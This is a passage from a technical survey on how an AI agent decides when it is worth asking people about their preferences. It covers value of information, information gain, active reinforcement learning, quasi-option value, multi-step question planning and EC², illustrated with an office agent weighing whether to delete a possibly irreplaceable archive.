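Learning more about the reward function does not always help an agent act better, because the agent may already know which of two actions is better without knowing by how much. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) therefore score demonstrations by how much information they provide about the regret of the agent's current policy, in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. PAC ("probably approximately correct") here means that the regret is below a tolerance ε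 with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting points, the best version of this method, which gave more weight to places the agent was likely to visit, reached zero true regret by the fiftieth query, and met the PAC criterion with ε = δ = 0.1. Without the weighting, the method did about as well as a score based on information gain about the reward function, or an older score based on tail risk (see the section on worst outcomes).

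The method only partly accounts for payoffs, because it sorts possible mistakes into those with no regret, those below a tolerance, and those above it. A loss barely over the tolerance therefore counts the same as a loss of 999. Deleting the archive has zero regret with probability 0.9999, so for any δ of 0.0001 or more, it meets the PAC criterion before the agent asks anything. A designer can choose a smaller δ, but the proven upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations grows in proportion to 1/δ. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.00001 raises that bound by a factor of 10,000, although the number needed may be much lower.

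*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) keeps information gain as the score but changes the beliefs it starts from. For example, someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may pay attention to the laptop on the table but neglect the distance to a person, so the robot learns something misleading about that distance. The method detects which features the teacher neglected and discards what the robot learned about them. Most of the uncertainty is then about those features, so information gain selects questions about them.

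In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0% over standard querying after five questions, and by 30.8% in the most favourable setting. It also improved the learned reward in a study with 12 participants, as did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about.

The method could still miss a rare danger when it decides which features are irrelevant. It asks a language model ten times whether each feature is relevant and takes the majority answer. The instructions count a feature as relevant only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and as irrelevant if this is unclear. A feature that matters for one archive in ten thousand would therefore count as irrelevant. The method pulls the weight of such a feature towards zero without fixing it there. Later answers could still change the weight, but the agent has little reason to ask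 about a feature it already treats as settled.

### What information gain does well

Information gain has one large practical advantage in that the agent does not need to know the payoffs. An agent that is learning what people want may have only a poor idea of how bad each mistake would be. If it wrongly estimates the loss from deleting an irreplaceable archive at 9, a calculation based on payoffs favors not asking, while the information gain from asking stays the same.

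Information gain also avoids the misleading zeros of the one-step value of information. A question has positive information gain whenever its answer can change the agent's probabilities, even if no single answer would change its decision. If answers are independent given the truth, repeating a question never supplies more information than asking it the first time, so a one-step agent can safely conclude from a score of zero that repeating the question would be uninformative too.

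Bajgar and colleagues use this property to prove that their PAC method makes progress. Until a policy meets the criterion, the agent has a significant chance of making a serious mistake in at least one state. An expert's behavior in that state would depend on whether the agent's choice is right, so a demonstration there supplies at least some minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the agent must eventually meet the criterion.

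Information gain can also uncover failures that nobody specified in advance. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) used it to choose driving situations for designers to examine, looking only one step ahead and representing beliefs with a particle filter. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the resulting reward functions led to fewer driving violations than those designed using random situations or situations that seemed difficult. The method often found cases where the current reward function failed, including near-collisions that broke none of the researchers' explicit rules.

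The experts in that study worked through four rounds of design with each method, and Mindermann and colleagues also fixed the number of queries in advance, so information gain was needed only to choose the next question. The office agent must also decide whether 0.00012 bits about the archive justify a query cost of 0.005, which requires an estimate of what the user could lose.

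## Counting the later decisions that an answer will inform

How much the user could lose depends partly on how many decisions rest on the same preference. So far, the office agent has had only one archive to delete. Suppose a records manager knows for certain whether the user needs it, but consulting her lowers the user's utility by 0.15. For one deletion, her answer is worth 0.0999, the value of perfect information, so the agent should delete the archive without consulting her.

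Now suppose that the agent will delete fifty archives over the coming year, and that the user needs either all of them or none. Each irreplaceable archive is a separate loss of 999. The agent can expect 50 × 0.9 = 45 without the answer and 50 × 0.9999 = 49.995 with it, so the answer is now worth about 5, more than thirty times its cost. But an agent that considers only the current deletion values the answer at 0.0999 every time, so it never consults the records manager and runs a one-in-ten-thousand risk of losing 49,950.

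Ignoring later decisions is a separate mistake from looking only one question ahead, and the agent has to correct both. If the agent can ask only a user who is right 80% of the time, one answer has zero value for each of the fifty deletions, so its total value is also zero. The agent has to count all the deletions and also estimate the value of several questions together.

Reusing an answer adds value only if the agent would otherwise repeat its mistake. If the user notices the first missing archive at once and stops the agent, the loss is one archive instead of fifty, and the records manager's answer is worth 0.0999 again. If the user notices after *k* deletions, the answer is worth 0.0999*k*, so it is worth asking for when *k* is at least two. The same preference must also apply to all the archives. If each archive had an independent chance of being irreplaceable, the agent would need fifty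 answers, none of them worth asking for.

### Preferences worth learning for later

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, study this problem for agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for the same person. In their example, asking which aircraft seat a user prefers costs 0.15 and improves each later booking by 0.05. No single booking justifies the question, but four bookings together gain 0.20. They value a missing preference *m* at time *t* by

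$$\text{value}(m)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[g_k(m)\big]-C(m),$$

where *g*<sub>k</sub>(*m*) is the gain from knowing *m* on task *k*, *T* is the last task, and *C*(*m*) is the cost of asking, including the risk of disclosing something private.

To estimate the sum, a language model predicts how often each kind of task will recur, and the agent works through sample tasks with and without the preference. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users with hidden preferences. Over 20 tasks, 34.4% of the preferences that were worth asking about and fit within the question budget were worth it only because the answers could be reused. An agent that valued each question by the current task learned 5.1% of these, while an agent using their method learned 80.3%. However, an agent that asked about every unknown preference did worse than one that never asked.

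Each task in this test had a payoff between 0 and 1, so missing a preference never risked a loss like that of an irreplaceable archive. The test shows that small gains can add up over later decisions, but the same sum applies to rare large losses.

### Paying to see a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn high rewards. If people supply the rewards, each one takes some of their time. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2016), Krueger, Evans and colleagues let the agent decide at every step whether to see the reward for its current action, at a query cost *c*. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it.

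The analysis begins with multi-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, whose average rewards it does not know. The best strategy is to query for a number of steps and then never again. If a query is not worthwhile now, it will be even less worthwhile at the next step, because the agent will know no more and have fewer decisions left.

Krueger and colleagues warn that a greedy agent can stop querying too soon, for the same reason as the one-step archive agent. Their remedy for bandits, the mind-changing cost heuristic, estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent queries if their total cost is less than an adjustable constant times the expected regret of committing now.

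With the constant set to 1, this rule gives the right result for a single archive and a user who is right 80% of the time, because two queries cost 0.01 and the expected regret is 0.0999. If the user is right only 55% of the time, the agent does better to delete at once, but the rule would have it start asking because twelve queries would cost 0.06, which is still less than the expected regret. The rule does not account for how unlikely twelve warnings in a row are.

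For problems with many situations, or states, Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of learning each reward separately. Their Greedy estimate measures how much better the current agent would do if it also knew that one reward. Their Omniscient estimate starts with an agent that knows every other reward and measures how much better it would do if it learned the last one. The Greedy estimate can miss the value of a reward that matters only in combination with other unknown rewards, while the Omniscient estimate includes that value but assumes the agent will learn the others.

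Either estimate then determines how many times to query action *a* in state *s*:

$$N(s,a)=\frac{k\cdot E\cdot \mathrm{VOI}[R(s,a)]}{c}.$$

Here *E* is the number of remaining episodes, or complete runs of the task, and *k* sets how readily the agent queries. Doubling the remaining episodes therefore doubles the number of queries. The experiments used *k* = 1, which lets the agent give up as much on queries about a reward as it expects to gain from knowing that reward, leaving no net gain.

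The bandit experiments ran for 10,000 steps with query costs of 2 and 50. The mind-changing heuristic never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in the cost. The other experiments ran for 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10, in three small environments:

- In a ten-state path that forked at the end, the two value-of-information estimates did best, because they did not waste queries on states that the agent could not avoid.
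- In a ten-state chain with a reward only at the end, they earned higher returns but spent too much on queries. A method that simulated several query limits and picked the best did better overall.
- In a 4-by-4 grid, the results were similar to those in the chain.

The value-of-information methods also queried too little in early episodes. They used a single sampled environment for each estimate. Learning a reward can be valuable on average but often has no value in a single sample, much as a small sample usually misses the irreplaceable archive. In the chain, never querying did remarkably well at the higher query cost. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation of their algorithms.

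### Later work on costly rewards

In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) had the agent simulate many possible futures before deciding whether to query. On 25 random problems, their method had an average return of 60.2, compared with 55.7 for querying each action the first *N* times the agent tried it and 48.5 for a version of the mind-changing heuristic. In environments with a fork, their method did best over 30 episodes, but the first-*N* rule did best over 50. In the largest of these environments, the first-*N* rule earned 42.9 and their method earned 32.9.

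Longer horizons make answers more valuable but make that value harder to find by simulation. A query is worthwhile only if the agent then uses the answer well for many steps, which doesn't happen in most simulated futures. In a bandit with 15 trials, the agent still wrongly ranked querying below not querying after 100,000 simulations.

In ordinary bandits, the worst-case regret grows with the square root of the number of decisions *T*. If the agent must pay to see rewards, the regret grows as *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, because telling two similar arms apart takes many queries and the agent pays for each one. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) gives a lower bound on any agent's regret that contains the term (*cKd*)<sup>1/3</sup>*T*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *c* is the cost of a query, *K* is the number of arms and *d* is the number of separate contexts. An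 eightfold rise in *c* doubles that term.

Other researchers have dropped the assumption that the agent can always observe its reward by accepting a penalty. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) includes test tasks in which rewards are visible only if the agent asks or switches on a monitor. In one task, an agent that starts avoiding the monitoring penalty too early never sees the rewards it needs to learn from. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, allow for rewards that stay hidden forever. Their agent tries to observe each reward and, after enough attempts, assumes the worst about any it has never seen. It therefore chooses gold bars over a path that might lead to either a snake or a treasure chest, even if the path leads to the treasure.

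*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which states' rewards people should label when they can label only a fixed number. The most useful labels either guided the agent along the best path or helped it return after a mistake.

In active reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward only after it has committed to an action, when a mistake may be irreversible. With the fifty archives, it would delete the first, give up 0.15 to learn whether that was a mistake, and then choose correctly for the other 49. On average, this preserves 98% of the answer's value, but a user whose archives are irreplaceable would already have lost one.

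### Information that comes from waiting

An agent may be able to learn more without asking anyone, by postponing an action it cannot undo. Economists call the value of what it learns this way quasi-option value. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). In the standard model, someone can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent, and the future benefits become clear only in the second period.

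For a two-day example, suppose again that there is one archive, and that tomorrow the records manager will send everyone a free list of irreplaceable archives. Freeing the disk space tomorrow is worth 5% less than freeing it today.

| Choice today | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 0.900 |
| Keep it, and decide tomorrow without the list | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 |
| Keep it, and decide tomorrow with the list | 0.95 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.950 |

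An agent that ignores the coming list compares the first two rows and deletes the archive today. If it takes the list into account, it should wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the quasi-option value as

$$\mathrm{QOV}=V^{l}(0)-V^{p}(0),$$

where 0 means postponing the action, *l* means expecting to learn in the meantime, and *p* means postponing without expecting to learn. For the archive, it is the difference between the last two rows, about 0.095.

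Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this value, like the value of free information in general, is never negative. He admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, which is the mistake the agent makes in the second row.

The agent gains only about 0.05 by waiting, not 0.095, because its alternative is to delete the archive today for 0.9. Investment theorists call this net gain option value. Fisher treats the two quantities as equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ when acting today already has a positive expected payoff, as it does here.

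A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. One of Traeger's examples is an investment that costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Investing now has an expected net payoff of 1. Waiting to learn the outcome gives a net payoff of 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average, so waiting is better only if payoffs keep more than two thirds of their value over the delay. The office agent should delete the archive today if waiting reduces the value of the disk space by more than about 10%.

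Delay also gains nothing if the uncertainty will remain, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out. The chapter warns against adding quasi-option value as a separate benefit. An agent that compares the first and third rows of the table has already counted the list, so adding a bonus for caution would count it twice.

### Acting first and being corrected

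If the agent can easily undo an action, it can act first and let the user object. Suppose it moves the archive to remote storage instead of deleting it. This frees the disk just as well, and a user who needs the archive can restore it with a loss of 2. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, so even a perfect answer does not justify a loss of 0.005. Asking would interrupt all 10,000 users to spare one of them a correction. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* reaches a related conclusion in economics, that uncertainty does not affect when to invest if the investor can reverse the investment.

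This works only if the user notices the mistake in time. If the remote storage erases the archive after a month and 10% of users who need it fail to notice before then, the expected loss rises to about 0.010. A perfectly reliable answer at 0.005 would then be worth buying. For acting first to be the better choice, about 95% of these users would have to notice in time. (The section on language-model assistants reports what user corrections achieve in practice.)

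Once the agent has permanently deleted an archive, a correction cannot recover it, however quickly the user responds. The correction can help only with later archives, so the agent has to learn about this one before it acts. All learning by trial and error has this limit, and guarantees of low regret under irreversible actions need the further assumptions covered in the section on keeping dangerous hypotheses.

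### When waiting does the damage

The archive example assumes that leaving the archive alone is harmless. The OECD describes how delay can itself do irreversible harm in the case of climate change. Warming continues while action is postponed, and its damage may be unrecoverable. People often argue for waiting until the science improves because money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable too.

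Suppose the office agent's disk is nearly full, and waiting until tomorrow carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of corrupting a database worth 999. The expected harm from waiting is 0.0999, about twice the 0.05 that the agent would gain from seeing the list. The agent should therefore delete the archive today, even though the deletion is permanent and the list would be free.

Asking the user has the same problem if the reply takes a day. Including the harm from the delay raises the total harm from asking from 0.005 to about 0.105. That exceeds the value of perfect information about the archive, so the agent should delete the archive without asking.

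## Planning several questions ahead

The one-step estimate for the archive is zero because it assumes that the agent must decide right after the next answer. The direct remedy is to count the option of asking again. Keep *V*(*b*) for the value of deciding now with beliefs *b*, write *W*(*b*) for the value of holding those beliefs when more questions are allowed, and let *c* be the query cost. Then

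$$W(b)=\max\Big\{V(b),\ \max_q\Big[-c+\sum_y P(y\mid q,b)\,W(b_y)\Big]\Big\}.$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position by the values of the positions it can lead to. The agent either decides now or takes a penalty to ask the best available question. After the answer, it updates its beliefs and faces the same choice again. Replacing *W* with *V* on the right-hand side gives the one-step rule.

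Because *W* appears on both sides of the equation, the calculation needs a starting point. The simplest way to get one is to limit the number of questions. An agent with no questions left has to decide, so *W* equals *V* in that position. The agent can then work backwards to positions with one question left, then two, and so on.

### The archive example, one question deeper at a time

If the agent could ask only one question, it would delete the archive after either answer. Asking therefore has a net value of −0.005, and deleting the archive immediately is better.

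When the agent can ask two questions, it asks one and deletes the archive if the answer is reassuring. If the answer is a warning, it asks the second question, and it leaves the archive alone only if that answer is also a warning. This plan protects the same archives as always asking both questions, but the agent asks four in five users only one. The average query cost falls from 0.01 to 0.006, and the net gain rises from 0.014 to 0.018.

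A third question changes what the agent does after two warnings. The probability that the archive is irreplaceable is then 0.0016 and deleting has a negative expected payoff, so an agent with no questions left would not delete and would get 0. If it can ask once more, there is an 80% chance of a reassuring answer, which would lower the probability to 0.0004 and make deleting worth 0.60. The position after two warnings is therefore worth about 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.005, or 0.47. This raises the value of the position after one warning to 0.81, compared with 0.60 from deleting immediately. At the start, the plan is worth 0.937, a net gain of 0.037 over deleting without asking.

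| Most questions allowed | Average number asked | Irreplaceable archives saved, per 100 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 64 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 51 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 74 | 0.054 |
| no limit | 3.3 | 94 | 0.077 |

The three-question plan has twice the net gain of the two-question plan. Among a million users, it loses 13 more irreplaceable archives, each counted as a loss of 999, but it frees disk space for about 32,000 more users who had given two warnings by mistake. Planning ahead maximises the expected payoff, so a designer who is especially concerned about the worst cases has to include that concern in the payoffs or use one of the criteria in the section on worst outcomes.

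With five questions available, the agent also starts to ask again after a reassuring first answer. With no limit on questions, the best plan is to keep asking until reassurances outnumber warnings by two and then delete the archive, or until warnings outnumber reassurances by ten and then leave it alone. This is a case of Wald's sequential test, which the section on stakes covers. The second threshold is high because forgoing a gain of 1 is as bad as asking 200 questions, so even a 96% probability that the archive is irreplaceable is slightly too low for the agent to stop asking and leave it alone. The assumption that one user's repeated answers are independent is also less plausible over a plan this long.

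### What the one-step rule still gets right

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies a program that decides which simulations to run before it makes a move. Each simulation takes time and may change the choice of move, so the same mathematics applies to asking questions. The paper proves three results comparing the best plan with the one-step rule.

When the one-step rule favors asking a question, the best plan also includes asking. The archive agent can therefore keep asking while the one-step value is positive, and needs to plan several questions ahead only when that value is too low to justify asking.

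If the one-step rule would stop now and in every position that later answers could lead to, then stopping is correct. The archive agent fails this test because the rule would stop at the start but would ask after one warning, when the probability is 0.0004. Failing the test does not mean that stopping is wrong. An agent that starts at a probability of one in 100,000 also fails, since the rule would begin to ask after three warnings, but the earlier calculation of the boundaries showed that this agent should delete at once.

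The expected number of questions in the best plan is at most the value of perfect information divided by the query cost. For the archive, this bound is 0.0999/0.005, or about 20, and the actual average is 3.3. The bound does not limit the length of any single conversation. A user whose archive is irreplaceable answers about 15 questions on average, and an unlucky mixture of answers can keep the agent asking for much longer.

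### How hard the full problem is

The archive problem is easy to solve because one number, warnings minus reassurances, summarizes everything the agent has heard. In general, the agent must also choose which question to ask, and the best first question can depend on how many will follow.

Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot that finds a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2 and jumping over a hole is worth 1, but either move in the wrong place destroys the robot, so it has to be certain before it acts. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since no other test can make it certain enough to act by itself. If it has time for two, it should first drop something into the gap and listen, then choose the second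 test based on what it hears. That plan has an expected value of 5/12, while starting with the best single test yields 1/3.

They then prove that planning such tests is PSPACE-hard in general, which is believed to be harder than NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard even when the true state determines the answer to every test. Given these results and those of Krause and Guestrin, no known algorithm can plan questions efficiently in every case, although particular cases such as the archive may be easy.

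In their setting, the agent profits only if it identifies the true state for certain. They show that a plan's quality then depends on each state's probability and utility only through their product. A state that is a thousand times rarer than another and a thousand times more important should therefore get exactly the same treatment. Any method that uses only the probabilities is solving a different problem.

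### Treating preferences as a hidden state

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, applied the Bellman equation to a user's whole utility function. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the model that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues later judged too hard to solve exactly for assistants. In Boutilier's version, the hidden state is what the user wants, which stays fixed. The system can ask a question, which changes only its beliefs, or make a decision, which ends the process. Its questions are standard gambles, in which the user says whether they prefer some outcome to a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *l* and the worst otherwise. The user sometimes answers wrongly.

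Boutilier shows the one-step rule failing in an example with no rare disaster. Six outcomes form a ring, and the user values two neighbouring ones at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05. A seventh, safe outcome is worth about 0.75. Six of the seven possible decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability, and the last leads to the safe outcome for certain. Suppose the system learns that the user values outcome 2 highly. The other highly valued outcome could still be 1 or 3, so aiming at either pair has an expected utility of about 0.725, just below the safe choice. Because no single answer can change the decision, a system using the one-step rule asks nothing and accepts 0.75, although a few well-chosen questions can identify the pair and raise the utility to about 0.95.

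To solve the model, Boutilier does most of the computation before the system interacts with any user. The program draws sample beliefs, calculates the value of each question at each one using its current estimates of later values, and fits a quadratic function to the results. For a problem with four outcomes, this took about three hours, after which choosing a question took hundredths of a second. The method isn't guaranteed to be close to optimal, and the fitted values were imprecise enough that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

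This looseness would be a serious problem with a catastrophic hypothesis. In two of the test problems, the equation was off by about 0.025 on average, on a scale where the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1. If the archive's payoffs of −999 and 1 are rescaled to 0 and 1, the net gain from asking is 0.000077, and an error of 0.025 is more than 300 times as large.

Two of the practical shortcuts are also risky. The program dropped low-weight components of its beliefs, and it asked a question only if the probability on each side of the dividing line exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001, it could never ask a question that separates the irreplaceable archive from everything else. Boutilier warns that careless pruning could make the system ignore important parts of its beliefs, but in the experiments the program judged importance only by weight.

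### Valuing a block of questions as one

A remedy that requires less computation keeps the one-step calculation but treats a set of measurements as one step. In *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, Tolpin and Shimony (2009) value each set as if the agent would take all the measurements in it and then decide. They encountered the problem while tuning industrial imaging machines, where the one-step rule almost never selected a highly uncertain setting for measurement, even when that setting was likely to turn out best.

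Allowing every possible set would take exponential time, so they restrict the sets. Their "blinkered" estimate considers only repeated measurements of the same item:

$$\mathrm{BVI}=\max_k\ \mathrm{MVI}^k,$$

where MVI<sup>*k*</sup> is the value of *k* measurements of that item, minus their cost. After finding the best block, the agent takes just one measurement and then calculates everything again. Carrying out the whole block without looking at the intermediate results did poorly in their tests.

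For the archive, the best block is seven questions, with a net value of 0.045, so the agent starts asking. After one reassuring answer, the probability is 0.000025, no block is worth asking, and the agent deletes. This rule yields a net gain of about 0.067, compared with 0.077 for the best plan. The rule does worse because it assumes the agent will ask every question in a block, whereas a planner that accounts for being able to stop partway finds one more question worthwhile.

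In simulations with two items and up to five measurements, the blinkered rule reduced regret in 15 of 16 combinations of noise and cost and tied in the other. With four items and up to ten measurements, it did better in 13, tied in one, and was very slightly worse in two. The theoretical guarantees are weaker than these results. When there are two items and the value of one is known, an agent that stops under the blinkered rule forgoes at most the cost of the measurements left in its budget. If measurements are free but limited in number, and measurements of different items don't reinforce one another, an agent using the blinkered rule gets at least 1/*n* of the best possible value for *n* items.

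Hay and colleagues improve the estimate by letting the agent plan several questions ahead, including when to stop, as long as all the questions are about one item. The agent can then solve a separate small problem for each item. The archive example has only one thing to ask about, so this method is optimal there. On a test with 25 options, it clearly outperformed every other rule they tried. The one-step rule soon reached positions where no single result could change its choice, and further reducing the penalty for each simulation did not help. In small-board Go, a related rule based on bounds for blocks of simulations won 64% of its games against a standard method at 10,000 simulations per move.

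A blinkered estimate can miss the value of measuring two options together. Suppose option A is worth 5.2 or 6.8 and option B is worth 4.2 or 5.8, each with equal probability. A looks better, with an average of 6 against 5. Measuring only one option can't change the choice, because A's low value of 5.2 still beats B's average and B's high value of 5.8 is still below A's average. Measuring both has a one-in-four chance of showing that B is better by 0.6, so the two measurements together are worth 0.15. The blinkered estimate is zero because it considers measuring only one of the options, however many times.

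Shperberg and Shimony, in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, trace this failure to uncertainty about the option that currently looks best. Adding measurements one at a time never stops too early if that option's value is known, the items are independent, and a single measurement reveals an item's value exactly. If the current favourite can also be measured, they suggest building two sets of measurements, one that excludes the favourite and one that includes it, and keeping the better set. On data about white wines, building a single set reached 99% of the best possible net value, and building two reached 99.3%. The advice to consider measuring the favourite even when that measurement looks worthless on its own suits catastrophic hypotheses, because they usually concern the favoured action. But the wines had broad, overlapping ranges of quality and no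 risk resembling a one-in-10,000 disaster, so the small gain there is a poor guide to how much the advice would help with an archive.

### Scores that never drop to a misleading zero

Another approach replaces the value of information with a score that a greedy rule can safely maximize. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) group hypotheses that lead to the same decision into classes, so the agent only needs to find out which class contains the true hypothesis. They draw an edge between every two hypotheses in different classes and weight it by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge when it rules out the hypothesis at either end. Their algorithm, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), chooses the question expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost, and stops when no edges remain.

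To see why the classes matter, imagine 10,000 equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of which makes the planned action dangerous. The agent can ask whether any given hypothesis is true, and the user always answers correctly. The agent only needs to ask about the dangerous hypothesis. Generalized binary search, which is equivalent to choosing by information gain when answers are error-free, gives all 10,000 questions the same score and may ask roughly 5,000 of them on average. EC² asks about the dangerous hypothesis first, because either answer cuts every edge.

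The guarantee rests on a property called adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a question can only shrink as the agent learns more. A question that looks worthless now will then stay worthless, so the greedy rule cannot miss a pair of questions that are useful only together. Golovin and colleagues prove that the expected cost of EC² is at most

$$2\ln\frac{1}{p_{\min}}+1$$

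times that of the best plan, where *p*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis. Greedily following the one-step value of information can instead cost in the order of *n*/log *n* times the best plan for *n* hypotheses. In their simulations of people choosing between lotteries, where the aim was to identify which economic theory the person followed, it did significantly worse than asking random questions. A fast approximation of EC² did best when the theories' parameters were known, and about as well as information gain when they were not.

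The guarantee weakens only slowly as a hypothesis gets rarer. At a probability of one in 10,000 the factor is about 19, and each further tenfold drop adds 4.6. It is NP-hard to do fundamentally better than a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Unreliable answers weaken the guarantee further, because EC² then treats every possible pattern of answers as a separate hypothesis, including the very unlikely ones. For seven questions about the archive, the least likely pattern is that the archive is irreplaceable and the user answers all seven wrongly. The factor then rises to about 42, which is too large to be useful when there are only seven questions to ask.

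A bigger difficulty is that EC² uses the losses only to decide which hypotheses belong in the same class. Like information gain, it therefore scores the trivial question about the report's format far above the one about the archive. EC² will still ask about the archive eventually, because it cannot finish while any edge remains, whereas an agent with a confidence cutoff might never ask. But EC² has no way to rule out a question as not worth asking, however little is at stake.

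Its stopping point therefore depends on how many questions the designer lists. With seven questions about the archive, the agent stops once the remaining answers could no longer change its decision. It asks 3.7 on average, for a net gain of 0.062, close to the 0.065 that a perfect planner could reach with the same limit. With fifty questions, it would need 25 reassuring answers before it could be sure, which would take about 31 questions and cost 0.156, more than perfect information is worth.

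Conitzer and Sandholm's result suggests a partial repair, weighting each hypothesis by its probability times its stakes, as the risk-sensitive particle filter does when it draws its sample. The guarantee would still hold, but it would apply to the average number of questions over the reweighted hypotheses, not to the number that real users are asked.

Relaxing the requirement of certainty is also dangerous. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that an agent with unreliable tests may be unable to cut every edge even after running every test, and therefore allows a chosen probability of error. This allowance has the same weakness as the PAC criterion, which the archive agent can meet before it asks anything.

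*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) covers problems in which one decision can work for several hypotheses. For example, a robot hand can press a button without knowing the button's exact position, and someone who wants a horror film may be happy with many of them. The hypotheses for which a decision succeeds form its region, and regions may overlap. The agent asks questions until all the remaining hypotheses lie inside one region. The algorithm generalises EC² by linking groups of *k* hypotheses instead of pairs, where *k* grows with the amount of overlap. Its questions take at most *k* ln(1/*p*<sub>min</sub>) + 1 times as much effort as those of the best plan, assuming that the true hypothesis fully determines every answer.

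Here too the weights are probabilities, and a decision either succeeds or fails. The result for the archive therefore depends on whether leaving it alone counts as a success when the user doesn't need it. If it does, leaving the archive succeeds under both hypotheses, so the agent never asks or deletes anything. If it doesn't, the agent must rule out one hypothesis completely, however much questioning that takes. Neither version reflects that keeping an unneeded archive forgoes a gain of only 1, while deleting a needed one loses 999.

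### When greedy choice is enough, and when it gets stuck

Some agents may not need to plan several questions ahead. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2017), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, study a decision-maker who takes a fixed number of samples in each period from several sources. The unknown quantities are normally distributed, and each source gives a different weighted sum of them plus noise. In each period, a greedy decision-maker takes the samples that most reduce uncertainty about the one quantity that affects the payoff.

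Greedy choice is provably optimal if the number of samples per period is large enough. It is optimal for any number of samples in separable environments, where observing one source does not change the relative value of the others. One example is a news source with several biases, together with separate sources about each bias. In almost all other cases within the model, greedy choice becomes optimal after a finite number of periods. This happens because accumulating evidence gradually changes the decision-maker's beliefs until each source supplies nearly independent information. The decision-maker can then judge each source separately, even those that were at first useful mainly in combination.

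These results hold for any payoffs, including a loss of 999, but they depend on bell-shaped beliefs, which represent a small, separate chance of disaster poorly. Like the results for the knowledge gradient, they also apply to a decision-maker who will take the samples regardless, so the archive agent cannot use them to decide whether to ask at all.

*Complementary Information and Learning Traps* (Liang and Mu, 2018) shows how the same greedy rule can fail when there are more sources than necessary. In its model, a series of researchers each make whichever observation is most informative at the time and pass on the results. Some observations are valuable only together. For instance, measurements of a brain chemical may tell researchers little until someone has developed a good way of measuring it, and a researcher gains little from developing a better method that they will not use.

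Whether the researchers get stuck depends on the smallest set of sources that complement one another in this way. Let *K* be the number of unknowns, including every source of bias. If the smallest such set has at least *K* sources, the researchers learn about all the unknowns by using it, and they eventually discover the best sources. If some such set has fewer than *K*, there are starting beliefs from which they will use it forever and never find the better ones. A single unbiased source counts as such a set, so an agent could get stuck asking a user who answers without bias but unreliably. Suppose the company's filing codes record exactly which archives matter, but the agent has to study a code book before it can read them. At each step, the agent learns more from asking the user another question than from either the codes or the book alone, so it keeps asking the user.

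An agent in such a trap will still eventually learn the truth, even from a poor source, if it consults the source indefinitely and the truth does not change. But it may learn arbitrarily slowly compared with the best plan, and an agent that is penalized for each question will stop long before it learns the truth. Liang and Mu suggest supplying enough free information of different kinds, or rewarding people for predictions based on many periods of observation instead of one. The office agent's designer could supply free information by giving the agent the code book at the start.

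## Choosing questions by the worst outcomes

If a designer thinks losing one irreplaceable archive is worse than failing to free disk space for 999 users, they can have the agent judge both its actions and its questions by how badly things could turn out.

### VaR, CVaR and maximum regret

Write *Z*<sub>a</sub>(θ) for the regret of action *a* when hypothesis θ is true. Value at risk (VaR), a measure that banks use, is the level of regret that the action exceeds only in the worst few per cent of cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average regret within those worst cases. For a chosen level α, such as 95%,

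$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(a)=\min\{x: P(Z_a\le x)\ge\alpha\},\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(a)\,du.$$

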